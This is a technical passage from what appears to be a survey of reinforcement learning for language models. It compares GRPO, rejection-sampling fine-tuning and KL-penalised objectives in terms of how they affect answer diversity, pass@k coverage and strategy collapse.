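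Choosing different training pairs can reverse the drop in variety without changing the DPO loss function. In the persona experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the pairs of valid and invalid outputs but added pairs in which a rare valid output was preferred to a common one. Distinct values rose to 45% of valid outputs with stored pairs and 54% with online ones. Online sampling therefore increased variety here, although it had halved it under ordinary DPO. A likely reason is that stored pairs keep favouring the same outputs even after those become common, whereas online sampling updates which outputs count as rare at each step.

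## GRPO against rejection sampling: the effect of wrong answers and fresh samples

GRPO and repeated RFT push the policy in the same direction on average when they train on a single prompt and draw a fresh batch of samples for every step. Real runs cover many prompts, learn from finite batches and often reuse old samples, so the two methods can produce quite different models.

### Which prompts get the most weight

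If each answer has its own logit, the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, ln(p_a/p_b), grows at a rate proportional to p_a − p_b. The table shows the factor that multiplies this difference. The factors for groups of eight come from the exact averages that Davis and Recht derive.

| Accuracy on the prompt | RFT, large groups | GRPO, large groups | RFT, groups of eight | GRPO, groups of eight |
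|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The large-group factors are (1 − ρ)/ρ for RFT and √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for GRPO. RFT therefore concentrates probability faster on hard prompts, while GRPO keeps concentrating it for longer on easy ones. With small groups, GRPO's effect on easy prompts is weaker because many groups contain no errors, and GRPO makes no update from those groups.

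With several prompts, these factors affect where variety disappears as well as how fast. Suppose the model has 10% accuracy on one prompt and 90% on another, with separate parameters for each. If both methods move the lead on the hard prompt equally far, GRPO initially moves the lead on the easy prompt nine times as far as RFT does, or about five times as far in groups of eight. At the same average accuracy, GRPO should therefore have lost more variety than RFT on easy prompts and less on hard ones. Recording the shares separately for easy and hard prompts would test this.

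Xiong and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation, the step that gives GRPO its particular weighting, increased reward only slightly once they had removed groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. But they used groups of four, and in a mixed group of that size the standard deviation is always 0.43 or 0.50, so dividing by it hardly changes the weights. In a mixed group of 64 it ranges from 0.12 to 0.50, and the division could matter more.

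### Correct-only and wrong-only training

Unlike RFT, GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong outputs. In large groups, wrong outputs contribute a fraction ρ of the expected update, where ρ is the model's accuracy on the prompt. Their share is 10% on a prompt with 10% accuracy and 90% on a prompt with 90% accuracy, so GRPO learns mostly from correct outputs on hard prompts and mostly from wrong outputs on easy ones.

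On average, pushing wrong answers down changes the shares of the correct ones exactly as much as pushing correct answers up. Training only on correct outputs with equal weights is REINFORCE, whose expected update is ∇ρ, where ρ is the probability of a correct output. Training only on wrong outputs, each with a weight of −1, gives an expected update of −∇(1 − ρ), which is also ∇ρ. This is true for any network, as long as each batch is fresh, is used for a single gradient step and gives every output the same weight regardless of length.

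The methods differ in their sampling noise. The table shows how one sampled output affects the four-answer example, with one logit per answer and a deliberately large step size of 1.

| Sampled output | Update | Shares of A / B / C afterwards | Change in ln(p_A/p_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (wrong) | Push down | 64 / 28 / 8 | +0.15 |
| A | Push up | 77 / 17 / 6 | +0.85 |
| B | Push up | 36 / 57 / 8 | −1.15 |
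| C | Push up | 46 / 27 / 27 | −0.15 |

On average, A's lead grows by 0.075 per sample under either kind of training, but the standard deviation of that change is 0.64 for correct-only training and 0.075 for wrong-only training. A penalty on D can't favour B or C by chance, because it raises the logits of A, B and C by fixed amounts. The penalties also stop when the model stops making errors, whereas correct-only training keeps shifting the shares at random, as repeated refitting does.

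Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The table gives results on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
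|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct outputs only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong outputs only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct outputs at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Correct-only training lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, while wrong-only training did not lower it and raised pass@1 slightly more. The AIME differences are less reliable, since a 6.7-point difference is only two problems. Entropy on the test set fell quickly under correct-only training and stayed close to the starting model's under wrong-only training, with GRPO in between.

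Zhu and colleagues argue that a penalty preserves diversity because it returns probability to other plausible tokens according to the probabilities the model already assigns them. But a penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, the same rule that widens A's lead in the example. Since the two methods have the same expected update, the gap between them must come from something the average leaves out. It could come from sampling noise, from taking several gradient steps per batch, or from dividing each output's loss by its length, as the experiment did. The model trained only on correct answers also solved more of the training prompts completely, so it may have lost more diversity simply because its training had progressed further.

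The fall in pass@256 is good evidence that correct-only training can damage coverage, but only indirect evidence about the shares.

Performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong outputs alone for hundreds of gradient steps, but not when they included correct outputs at one-tenth weight. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct-only and wrong-only training worked about equally well on tasks where the model was already strong, but correct-only training was consistently better on logic problems where the model was weak. A likely reason is that when almost every output is wrong, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. *ResRL* adds that penalizing wrong outputs can suppress whatever they have in common with correct ones.

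This may also explain an apparent conflict with the ablation by Xiong and colleagues. They started from plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, and found that skipping prompts where every output was wrong improved reward more than any other single change. In groups of four, skipping these prompts changes the expected update from 2∇ρ to [2 − (1 − ρ)³]∇ρ. The direction stays the same, and the weight falls most on the hardest prompts, by up to half. So the benefit comes from the lower weight or from less noise, and Xiong and colleagues suspect high variance. Their ablation used Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged only 13.1% on the mathematics tests before training, while Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models, which are much stronger at mathematics.

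### RAFT with fresh samples

RAFT scores close to GRPO when both draw new samples in every round. Xiong and colleagues trained on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per round and four outputs per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT but still trains only on correct outputs. The scores are average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

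| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Most of the difference between RAFT and GRPO disappeared without using wrong outputs. For Qwen, adding the ratio and clipping to RAFT closed 3.8 of the 4.0 points. Clipping was essential, since RAFT with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT.

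RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed and fell behind. Its entropy also dropped faster, and the researchers attribute the later slowdown to lost exploration. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy steadier and improved results in the later rounds. The two methods ended with similar accuracy, so fewer errors probably don't explain the whole difference in entropy. But the entropy curves also include wrong answers, so they can't show whether RAFT++ spread probability less evenly among the correct ones.

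### What stored samples change

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss of one-off RFT is a KL divergence from a simple target. Let p be the reference model restricted to correct outputs, so that p(y) = π₀(y)/ρ₀ when y is correct and zero otherwise. Filtered samples from the reference model are samples from p, and their average loss is

−Σ p(y) ln π(y) = KL(p‖π) + a constant

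The minimum is at π = p, which keeps the shares at 60/30/10.

The policy departs from those shares during training. With exact gradients and one logit per answer, the first step has the same direction as GRPO's, so A's share of the correct probability rises at first. It peaks at about 65% when accuracy is just over 80%, then falls to about 62% by 95% accuracy because the stored data still contain B and C in their original proportions. With fresh samples, A's share reaches 79% by 95% accuracy, because A makes up more of the correct samples as its lead grows.

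Prompt weights also matter again when training uses stored samples. If the developer draws the same number of samples for each prompt and keeps every correct one, a prompt with 90% accuracy supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10%. Repeated RFT that averages over the correct outputs in each group avoids this imbalance and gives more weight to the hard prompt.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether one-off RFT can match GRPO on the same prompts. The task was to apply a series of filters and arithmetic operations to a range of integers and report a single number. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and success criterion before training. Each main condition was run with three seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, training a small set of added weights. RFT drew 192 samples per prompt at the start, while GRPO drew 64 fresh outputs at each of 300 steps, with no KL penalty. To avoid a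 weak baseline, Chaudhry searched over learning rates and training lengths for RFT in 27 runs, but used one existing recipe for GRPO.

The main comparison used 73 prompts that the starting model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. In the table, greedy accuracy is the score when the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of random samples | Pass@64 |
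|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| One-off RFT | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of RFT | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led one-off RFT by 10.9 points in greedy accuracy. It drew more samples in this comparison (19,200 against 14,016), but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets where both methods drew the same number of samples.

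Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest policy, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points (about 30%). Chaudhry added this condition after seeing the main test results. The gain is not much larger than the 2.3-point difference that running the same model on a different machine could make. It also can't be credited to fresh samples alone, because the three-round version used more training examples and optimiser steps. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of wrong outputs, comparison within groups, 300 refreshes instead of three, a higher learning rate and more samples.

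Prompt weights probably matter too. When RFT used 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, only 595 of its 7,961 training examples came from the hard ones, and most of GRPO's improvement on that set was on hard test problems. GRPO shifted away from solved prompts automatically, because groups with uniform results produce no update. The proportion of such groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. Restricting RFT to the 73 informative prompts lowered its score by 2.7 points compared with the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage. But this version still had no limit on examples per prompt, so the easier prompts continued to dominate the training data.

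RAFT's near-tie with GRPO is consistent with this result. RAFT sampled new answers in every round and could draw on hundreds of thousands of problems, while Chaudhry's RFT trained for several passes over stored answers to at most 100 prompts.

The study did not measure diversity among correct answers. Its closest measure is pass@64 on 100 test problems. All the trained models scored slightly below the starting model on it, but the differences were within the sampling uncertainty. So the study shows that GRPO learned more than this form of RFT, but not which method preserved more ways of solving a problem.

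### A family of objectives between RFT and GRPO

Kruszewski and colleagues connect the two methods through the α-divergences, a family of distances between the policy π and the target p. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0 this becomes KL(p‖π), the loss of one-off RFT. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL(π‖p), and the update approaches plain REINFORCE, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Training samples from the current policy and gives each correct output a weight of

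[p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) = [reference share / (ρ × current share)]^(1−α)

The algorithm gives wrong outputs a weight of zero, then subtracts a baseline computed from the other outputs in the group. Suppose accuracy is 90%, A's share has grown from 60% to 80%, and C's has shrunk from 10% to 3%. At α = 0.25, the weights are 0.87 for A and 2.67 for C, which pulls C back towards its original share. At α = 0.999, both weights are almost 1, so nothing counteracts A's lead.

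The paper places rejection sampling in general at the α = 0 end of the family, but its proof requires samples from the reference model. Repeated RFT uses fresh samples instead, so it does not belong there. Its expected update on a prompt has the same direction as the update at the other end.

The divergence also splits into a cost for errors and a cost for changed shares:

D_α(π, p) = (1 − ρ^α) / [α(1 − α)] + ρ^α × D_α(current shares, reference shares)

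This makes the trade-off between precision and coverage easy to calculate. A policy that always answers A has the same divergence as one that keeps the 60/30/10 shares but makes some errors when the second policy's accuracy is 0.6^((1−α)/α), which is 22% at α = 0.25, 94% at α = 0.9 and 99.95% at α = 0.999. At α = 0.999, removing one error in 2,000 answers therefore lowers the divergence about as much as keeping both B and C. When α is near 1, the quantity 1 − α has almost the same effect as the KL strength β.

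Kruszewski and colleagues tested the family on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. The GRPO run had no KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation. The last column is the entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems the model used in its proofs.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas used |
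|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |

Higher values of α raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage and variety, and α = 0.999 behaved much like GRPO, as the theory predicts. The gains in coverage at low α are small, since two points of pass@256 correspond to four problems. Coverage drops by a larger amount at high α, and entropy clearly falls. Entropy is calculated over failed attempts as well as successful ones, so some of the fall may come from removing errors.

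All these runs drew fresh samples, including the one at α = 0, which kept most of its variety. Training on fresh samples therefore doesn't have to concentrate probability if the weights correct for answers that have become more common. The experiment had no one-off RFT run, so it doesn't show whether stored samples would have done as well.

The paper attributes GRPO's loss of variety to the "mode-seeking" divergence KL(π‖p). But a sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum at every α. Either the network can't represent that optimum well and each α leads to a different compromise, or α changes the path training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to tell these apart, in which α starts low and rises gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the training path matters. If it has the same coverage, the compromise at the end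 of training is the likelier cause.

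## Do trained models lose correct answers they could once produce?

After training, a model can stop solving some problems altogether, or it can still solve them but by fewer methods. Pass@k detects only the first kind of loss, yet most of the published dispute is about pass@k, specifically whether the starting model, given enough attempts, solves more problems than the trained one.

### Starting models that catch up

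The best-known evidence of loss comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO and related methods on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. The trained models solved more problems with a single answer, but the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of answers and then overtook them. With 128 answers per problem, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points on the Minerva mathematics problems.

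They also followed one GRPO run over time, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test pass@1 | Omni-MATH test pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

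Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. Training with a checker doesn't automatically reduce coverage. In a comparison of six algorithms that included the 150-step GRPO model, three scored slightly above the starting model's 69.1% coverage on the Omni-MATH test problems.

The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of 51 programming problems, the trained model failed four that the starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

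Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one on 64% of problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with an accuracy below 5%. On AIME, the starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On the easier GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing isn't the main reason the starting model catches up. The programming results also support this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

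When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the starting model's. Overconfidence at the chosen temperature therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found the same crossing in theorem proving with Lean. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems, drawing 32 proofs for each, and tested it on 200 others. Training substantially raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but the starting model scored higher at the largest values of k, up to 512.

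To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems and ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the starting model. Training more often raised the probability of correct proofs that ranked higher, and almost never raised that of the lowest-ranked correct proofs. The number of different proofs per step also fell during training. The feedback loop would produce this pattern, and they too suspect the optimiser rather than GRPO's loss. However, longer proofs tend to have lower total probability, so the ranking partly reflects length. Two proofs with different text can also use the same argument.

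The paper also reports a counterexample, DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of this prover, which solved 87.5% of the 200 test theorems at k = 128, against 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek didn't release its training problems, so they may overlap with the test theorems, but its model also scored higher than the starting model on the standard benchmark miniF2F, by 51.2% to 49.2%.

### What the averages hide

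Pass@256 matters to someone who can draw 256 answers and pick out a correct one, which is realistic for Lean proofs and for code with good tests. Someone who reads only one answer needs high pass@1, and the trained models are clearly better on that measure.

GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy and its loss over many attempts can both be modest. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5%, slightly more than the starting model achieves with two attempts (76.2%). The starting model was ahead at eight attempts, and at 256 it led by 96.2% to 93.0%. Some of the usual gain from training also comes from putting answers in the expected place, since the starting model's scores rose when the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box in the output.

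The same study gives the most direct evidence that models can gain solvable problems through training as well as lose them. The researchers identified problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass over the training data. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before.

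Some problems switch between solved and unsolved because of sampling noise. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 without any training. The right baseline is therefore a second set of samples from the starting model.

In a further experiment, training only on problems where all eight sampled outputs were wrong raised pass@256 above the starting model's on hard benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the declines tended to grow with the success rate. The researchers conclude that updates on problems the model can already solve cause the loss. But the choice of problems also changes the kind of update, since eight wrong outputs produce only penalties and eight correct ones produce only rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that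 penalties alone preserved coverage on ordinary problems, so the benefit may come from the penalties rather than the unsolved problems.

Other experiments show no loss on the trained subject. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and reached almost the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the overtraining study, but coverage rose instead of falling.

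| | Overtraining study | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 7,500, around 20 passes | About 17,000 |
| Sampling temperature in the test | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Pass@1 after training | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Pass@64 before training | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Pass@64 after training | 91.0% | 96.8% |

Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much coverage they lose. The difference could come from the training data, the temperature, the scoring rule or the choice of checkpoint, since Jin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. Averaged over their other four mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. Outside mathematics, pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 72.9% on an instruction-following test but rose on programming problems.

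### More training, or more of the same problems?

Supporters of prolonged training argue that the crossing is temporary. ProRL and its successors report that much longer runs produce solutions the starting model did not find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

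The runs that got worse with time do not refute this, because they repeated a small set of problems instead of training for longer on new ones. Yue and colleagues used 128 prompts per step, so 450 steps on 2,000 problems amount to about 29 passes over them. In the overtraining study, going from 5 passes to 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fair test would hold the number of updates fixed and vary only the number of distinct problems.

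Finding a solution that the starting model missed also doesn't prove that training made it possible, because the starting model gives almost every possible output some probability. A solution it missed at k = 1,024 might have appeared at k = 100,000. This may not matter much in practice, since a method that makes a one-in-100,000 solution reliable has extended what the model can do, even if it only moved probability around. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues that training only moves probability. In its experiments, training changed the output distribution without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. That result is about how the model improves and doesn't settle which solutions it can still produce after training.

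The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and most of the newer experiments use models with 7 billion or fewer. It is still unclear whether the crossing occurs in much larger models.

### How progress on one problem can cost another

The mechanism that makes a model stop solving a problem is different from the one that concentrates probability among the problem's correct answers. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that if each problem had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient, neither accuracy nor pass@k could fall on any problem. Liu concludes that the base model's pass@k can overtake the trained model's only if problems share strategies.

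Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 20% only with geometry, and that the right method works 90% of the time. A model that picks each method half the time on every problem will solve each one 45% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model choose algebra more often.

| Chance of trying algebra | Accuracy on algebra problems | Accuracy on geometry problems | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
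|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 45.0% | >99.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 66.6% | 95.6% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.9% | 71.5% | 82.7% |

Liu's theorem generalises this. If each strategy is the only one that solves some group of problems, any change in the mixture that raises average accuracy must lower accuracy on at least one problem. The exact condition is that some set of positive problem weights gives every strategy the same weighted success rate. In the example, weighting one algebra problem and one geometry problem equally satisfies this condition.

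A strategy can be the best one for some problem and still lose probability without creating this trade-off. Liu gives an example with three problems and three strategies, each the best at one problem. The third strategy succeeds 96%, 96% and 100% of the time on the three problems, so probability can move to it from the two specialists without lowering accuracy on any problem. Even when accuracy falls on some problem, the pass@k curves may not cross. Liu proves that they cross if, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success.

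The theorem assumes that the model uses the same mixture of strategies on every problem and never gets better at carrying them out. A model that learns to recognise geometry problems could use geometry on those and algebra on the rest, reaching 90% on both. Liu's claim that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore holds only under these assumptions. The theorem still explains how a model could stop solving some problems even if training never rewards a wrong answer.

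Sampling noise is another possible cause. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the crossing to finite samples, which can make the policy commit to the wrong mode when there are several. It adds that sharpening helps on easy prompts, but the policy needs to keep its entropy on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. GRPO makes no update from groups in which every answer is wrong, so the policy would have to commit to the wrong mode through updates from groups with both right and wrong answers, or from other prompts.

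### Why token entropy is a poor substitute for counting solutions

Many studies infer from falling token entropy that a model has lost solutions. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that entropy is linked to the variety of a model's outputs. They trained under four settings that raised or lowered entropy and measured the share of word sequences in the outputs that were unique. This share correlated closely with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

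But unique word sequences measure only wording, so two paraphrases of one proof raise the score, and a wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. Coverage was much less closely related to entropy. Across training runs, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics competition to 0.13 on another, and it was negative for programming and instruction following. Plain GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.12 and an average pass@64 of 74.4% on mathematics, while a version with a higher upper clipping limit ended with an entropy of 0.54 and a pass@64 of 73.8%.

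Averaging over tokens explains part of this, as it does for reference drift. If a single token determines which method a model uses, losing one of two methods barely changes the average over a long output. A slight change in how much the model's phrasing varies would change the average more.

Falling entropy doesn't reliably show that errors are disappearing, either. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave clearly higher probability per token to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident in its mistakes too. Pushing entropy down further made this overconfidence worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it.

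### Strategy collapse and the late drop in accuracy

The October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues makes the strongest claim on the side of loss, which is that concentration eventually destroys accuracy itself. It groups outputs by how they affect one another during training. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of ln π(yᵢ) with respect to the model's parameters. A small update on output j, with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, changes the log-probability of output i by about

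η × Aⱼ × Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

If Kᵢⱼ is positive, rewarding one output also makes the other more likely. In the four-answer example with separate logits, K for A and B is 0.365 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −0.085, so rewarding A slightly lowers the log-probability of B.

Two outputs are neighbours if K between them is positive and their values of K with every other sampled output are nearly the same. A strategy is a set of outputs with identical neighbours. Requiring identical neighbours is necessary because one output can resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third. On correct MATH-500 solutions, these strategies matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

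The concentration theorem covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes that:

- training and test prompts come from the same distribution, with many of each;
- accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 for the first 1/η steps;
- the learning rate is far below the clipping limit, and 1/η is far above the output length but far below its cube.

A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and outputs of 1,000 tokens fit the last condition. Under these conditions, with high probability, one strategy holds nearly all the probability on a prompt after an initial period that has far fewer steps than an output has tokens. This includes the probability of the strategy's failed outputs, so dropping a method that rarely works would also count as concentration.

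A second theorem gives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies, and this bound rises with accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that training shrinks the number of strategies until it falls below the bound, and that accuracy must then drop. This doesn't follow in general, because a policy that always gives the correct answer A to a prompt has only one strategy for it and perfect accuracy. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many strategies are too few.

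Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Under all five recipes, accuracy on AIME 2026 first improved and later fell abruptly. Qwen3-4B started at 13.3% and reached between 40.0% and 43.3% in the main comparison, depending on the recipe. Tests with prompts also suggested that the models could no longer use some of their earlier strategies.

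As a warning signal, the researchers measured how far the outputs' gradients point the same way:

MEI = |Σ vᵢ|² / Σ |vᵢ|²

where vᵢ is the gradient of output i's log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is about 1 for unrelated outputs, and it passed an alarm level of 1.013 before accuracy fell. GPQA, a science test with four options per question, was an exception, with no accuracy collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that its prompts share the same few possible answers, which breaks an assumption of the second theorem.

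A run by Yu and colleagues suggests that such a drop can have a cause other than lost strategies. One of their 7-billion-parameter models, trained with a GRPO variant called Clip-Cov, scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Just before the fall, it still had 93.5% of its original effective number of correct strategies. Its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The run doesn't directly refute the theorem, because Yu and colleagues group solutions by meaning rather than by gradients, and Clip-Cov is not among the five recipes. But 93.5% retention after thousands of steps is hard to reconcile with a theorem that predicts near-total concentration much earlier. To show that lost strategies cause the drop, an experiment would have to rule out runaway length and missing answers.

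### Counting valid solutions

Settling the dispute requires counting distinct valid solutions before and after training, and Yu and colleagues come closest to doing this. Every trained model they could measure had a smaller effective number of correct strategies than its starting model, but pass@64 didn't always fall. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the effective number fell by about 6%, while pass@64 on MATH-500 went from 92.8% to 93.0%. Trained models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison includes only six models at one size and five at the other.

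Their comparison didn't match models on accuracy, and a model with more correct outputs has more chances to show a rare solution method. A better experiment would save checkpoints from several training methods and compare those with equal accuracy on the same problems. The starting model will usually be less accurate, so the researcher would keep sampling until every model had, say, 200 valid solutions per problem. People or an audited judge model would then check the reasoning and group the solutions by solution method, without being told which model wrote them.

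All models should also use the same temperature, preferably 1.0, which most of these runs use for sampling during training. If one token determines which of three methods a model uses, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, sampling at 0.6 changes them to about 73%, 23% and 4%. This reduces the effective number of methods from 2.45 to 2.0 without any training.

Finally, the researcher would have to distinguish lost methods from rare ones. A method used in 1% of valid solutions has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 200 valid solutions. If training cuts its share to 0.05%, that chance falls to about 10%, and the method will usually look lost. In a sample of 5,000 valid solutions, it would still have a 92% chance of appearing.

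## Does a penalty for leaving the reference model prevent concentration?

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, equally good answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so the penalty should prevent concentration among them in any run that reaches the optimum. Real runs usually stop well before that, so the outcome depends on how strongly the penalty pushes up the probability of an answer that is becoming rare. At common values of β, this push is very weak.

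### What the drift pays for

The table splits the drift in the four-answer example into its accuracy and share parts as ordinary gradient ascent on logits proceeds without a penalty.

| Accuracy | Shares of A / B / C | Accuracy part | Share part | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 66.8 / 25.7 / 7.4 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 74.3 / 20.5 / 5.3 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 79.2 / 16.7 / 4.0 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
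| 99% | 88.5 / 9.5 / 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 99.9% | 95.8 / 3.5 / 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

Most of the drift from the reference model comes from correcting errors. The drift that comes from shifting probability among correct outputs grows late, and between 95% and 99.9% accuracy it increases more than the drift from correcting errors does.

A single KL figure can't show whether the policy lost variety. If accuracy were 99% and three correct answers split the correct probability 36/32/32, the KL would also be 0.84, but the effective number of correct answers would be 3.0 instead of 1.5.

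### The pull on a rare answer

Raising the logit of answer i by a small amount raises pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Substituting these rates into the derivative of KL(π‖π₀) gives the penalty's push on the logit:

push on zᵢ = −β × pᵢ × [ln(pᵢ/π₀ᵢ) − KL(π‖π₀)]

When an answer has lost probability relative to the reference, the bracket is negative, so the penalty pushes the answer back up. But as the answer's probability pᵢ approaches zero, pᵢ shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows in magnitude, so the push also approaches zero.

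For KL(π₀‖π), which is closer to what GRPO's usual code penalises, the push is β(π₀ᵢ − pᵢ). As an answer's probability pᵢ approaches zero, this push approaches βπ₀ᵢ rather than zero. The table shows both pushes at the 99% point of the path.

| Answer | Reference probability | Current probability | Push from KL(π‖π₀) | Push from KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.876 | −0.206β | −0.576β |
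| B | 0.15 | 0.094 | +0.122β | +0.056β |
| C | 0.05 | 0.021 | +0.035β | +0.029β |
| D (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.010 | +0.048β | +0.490β |

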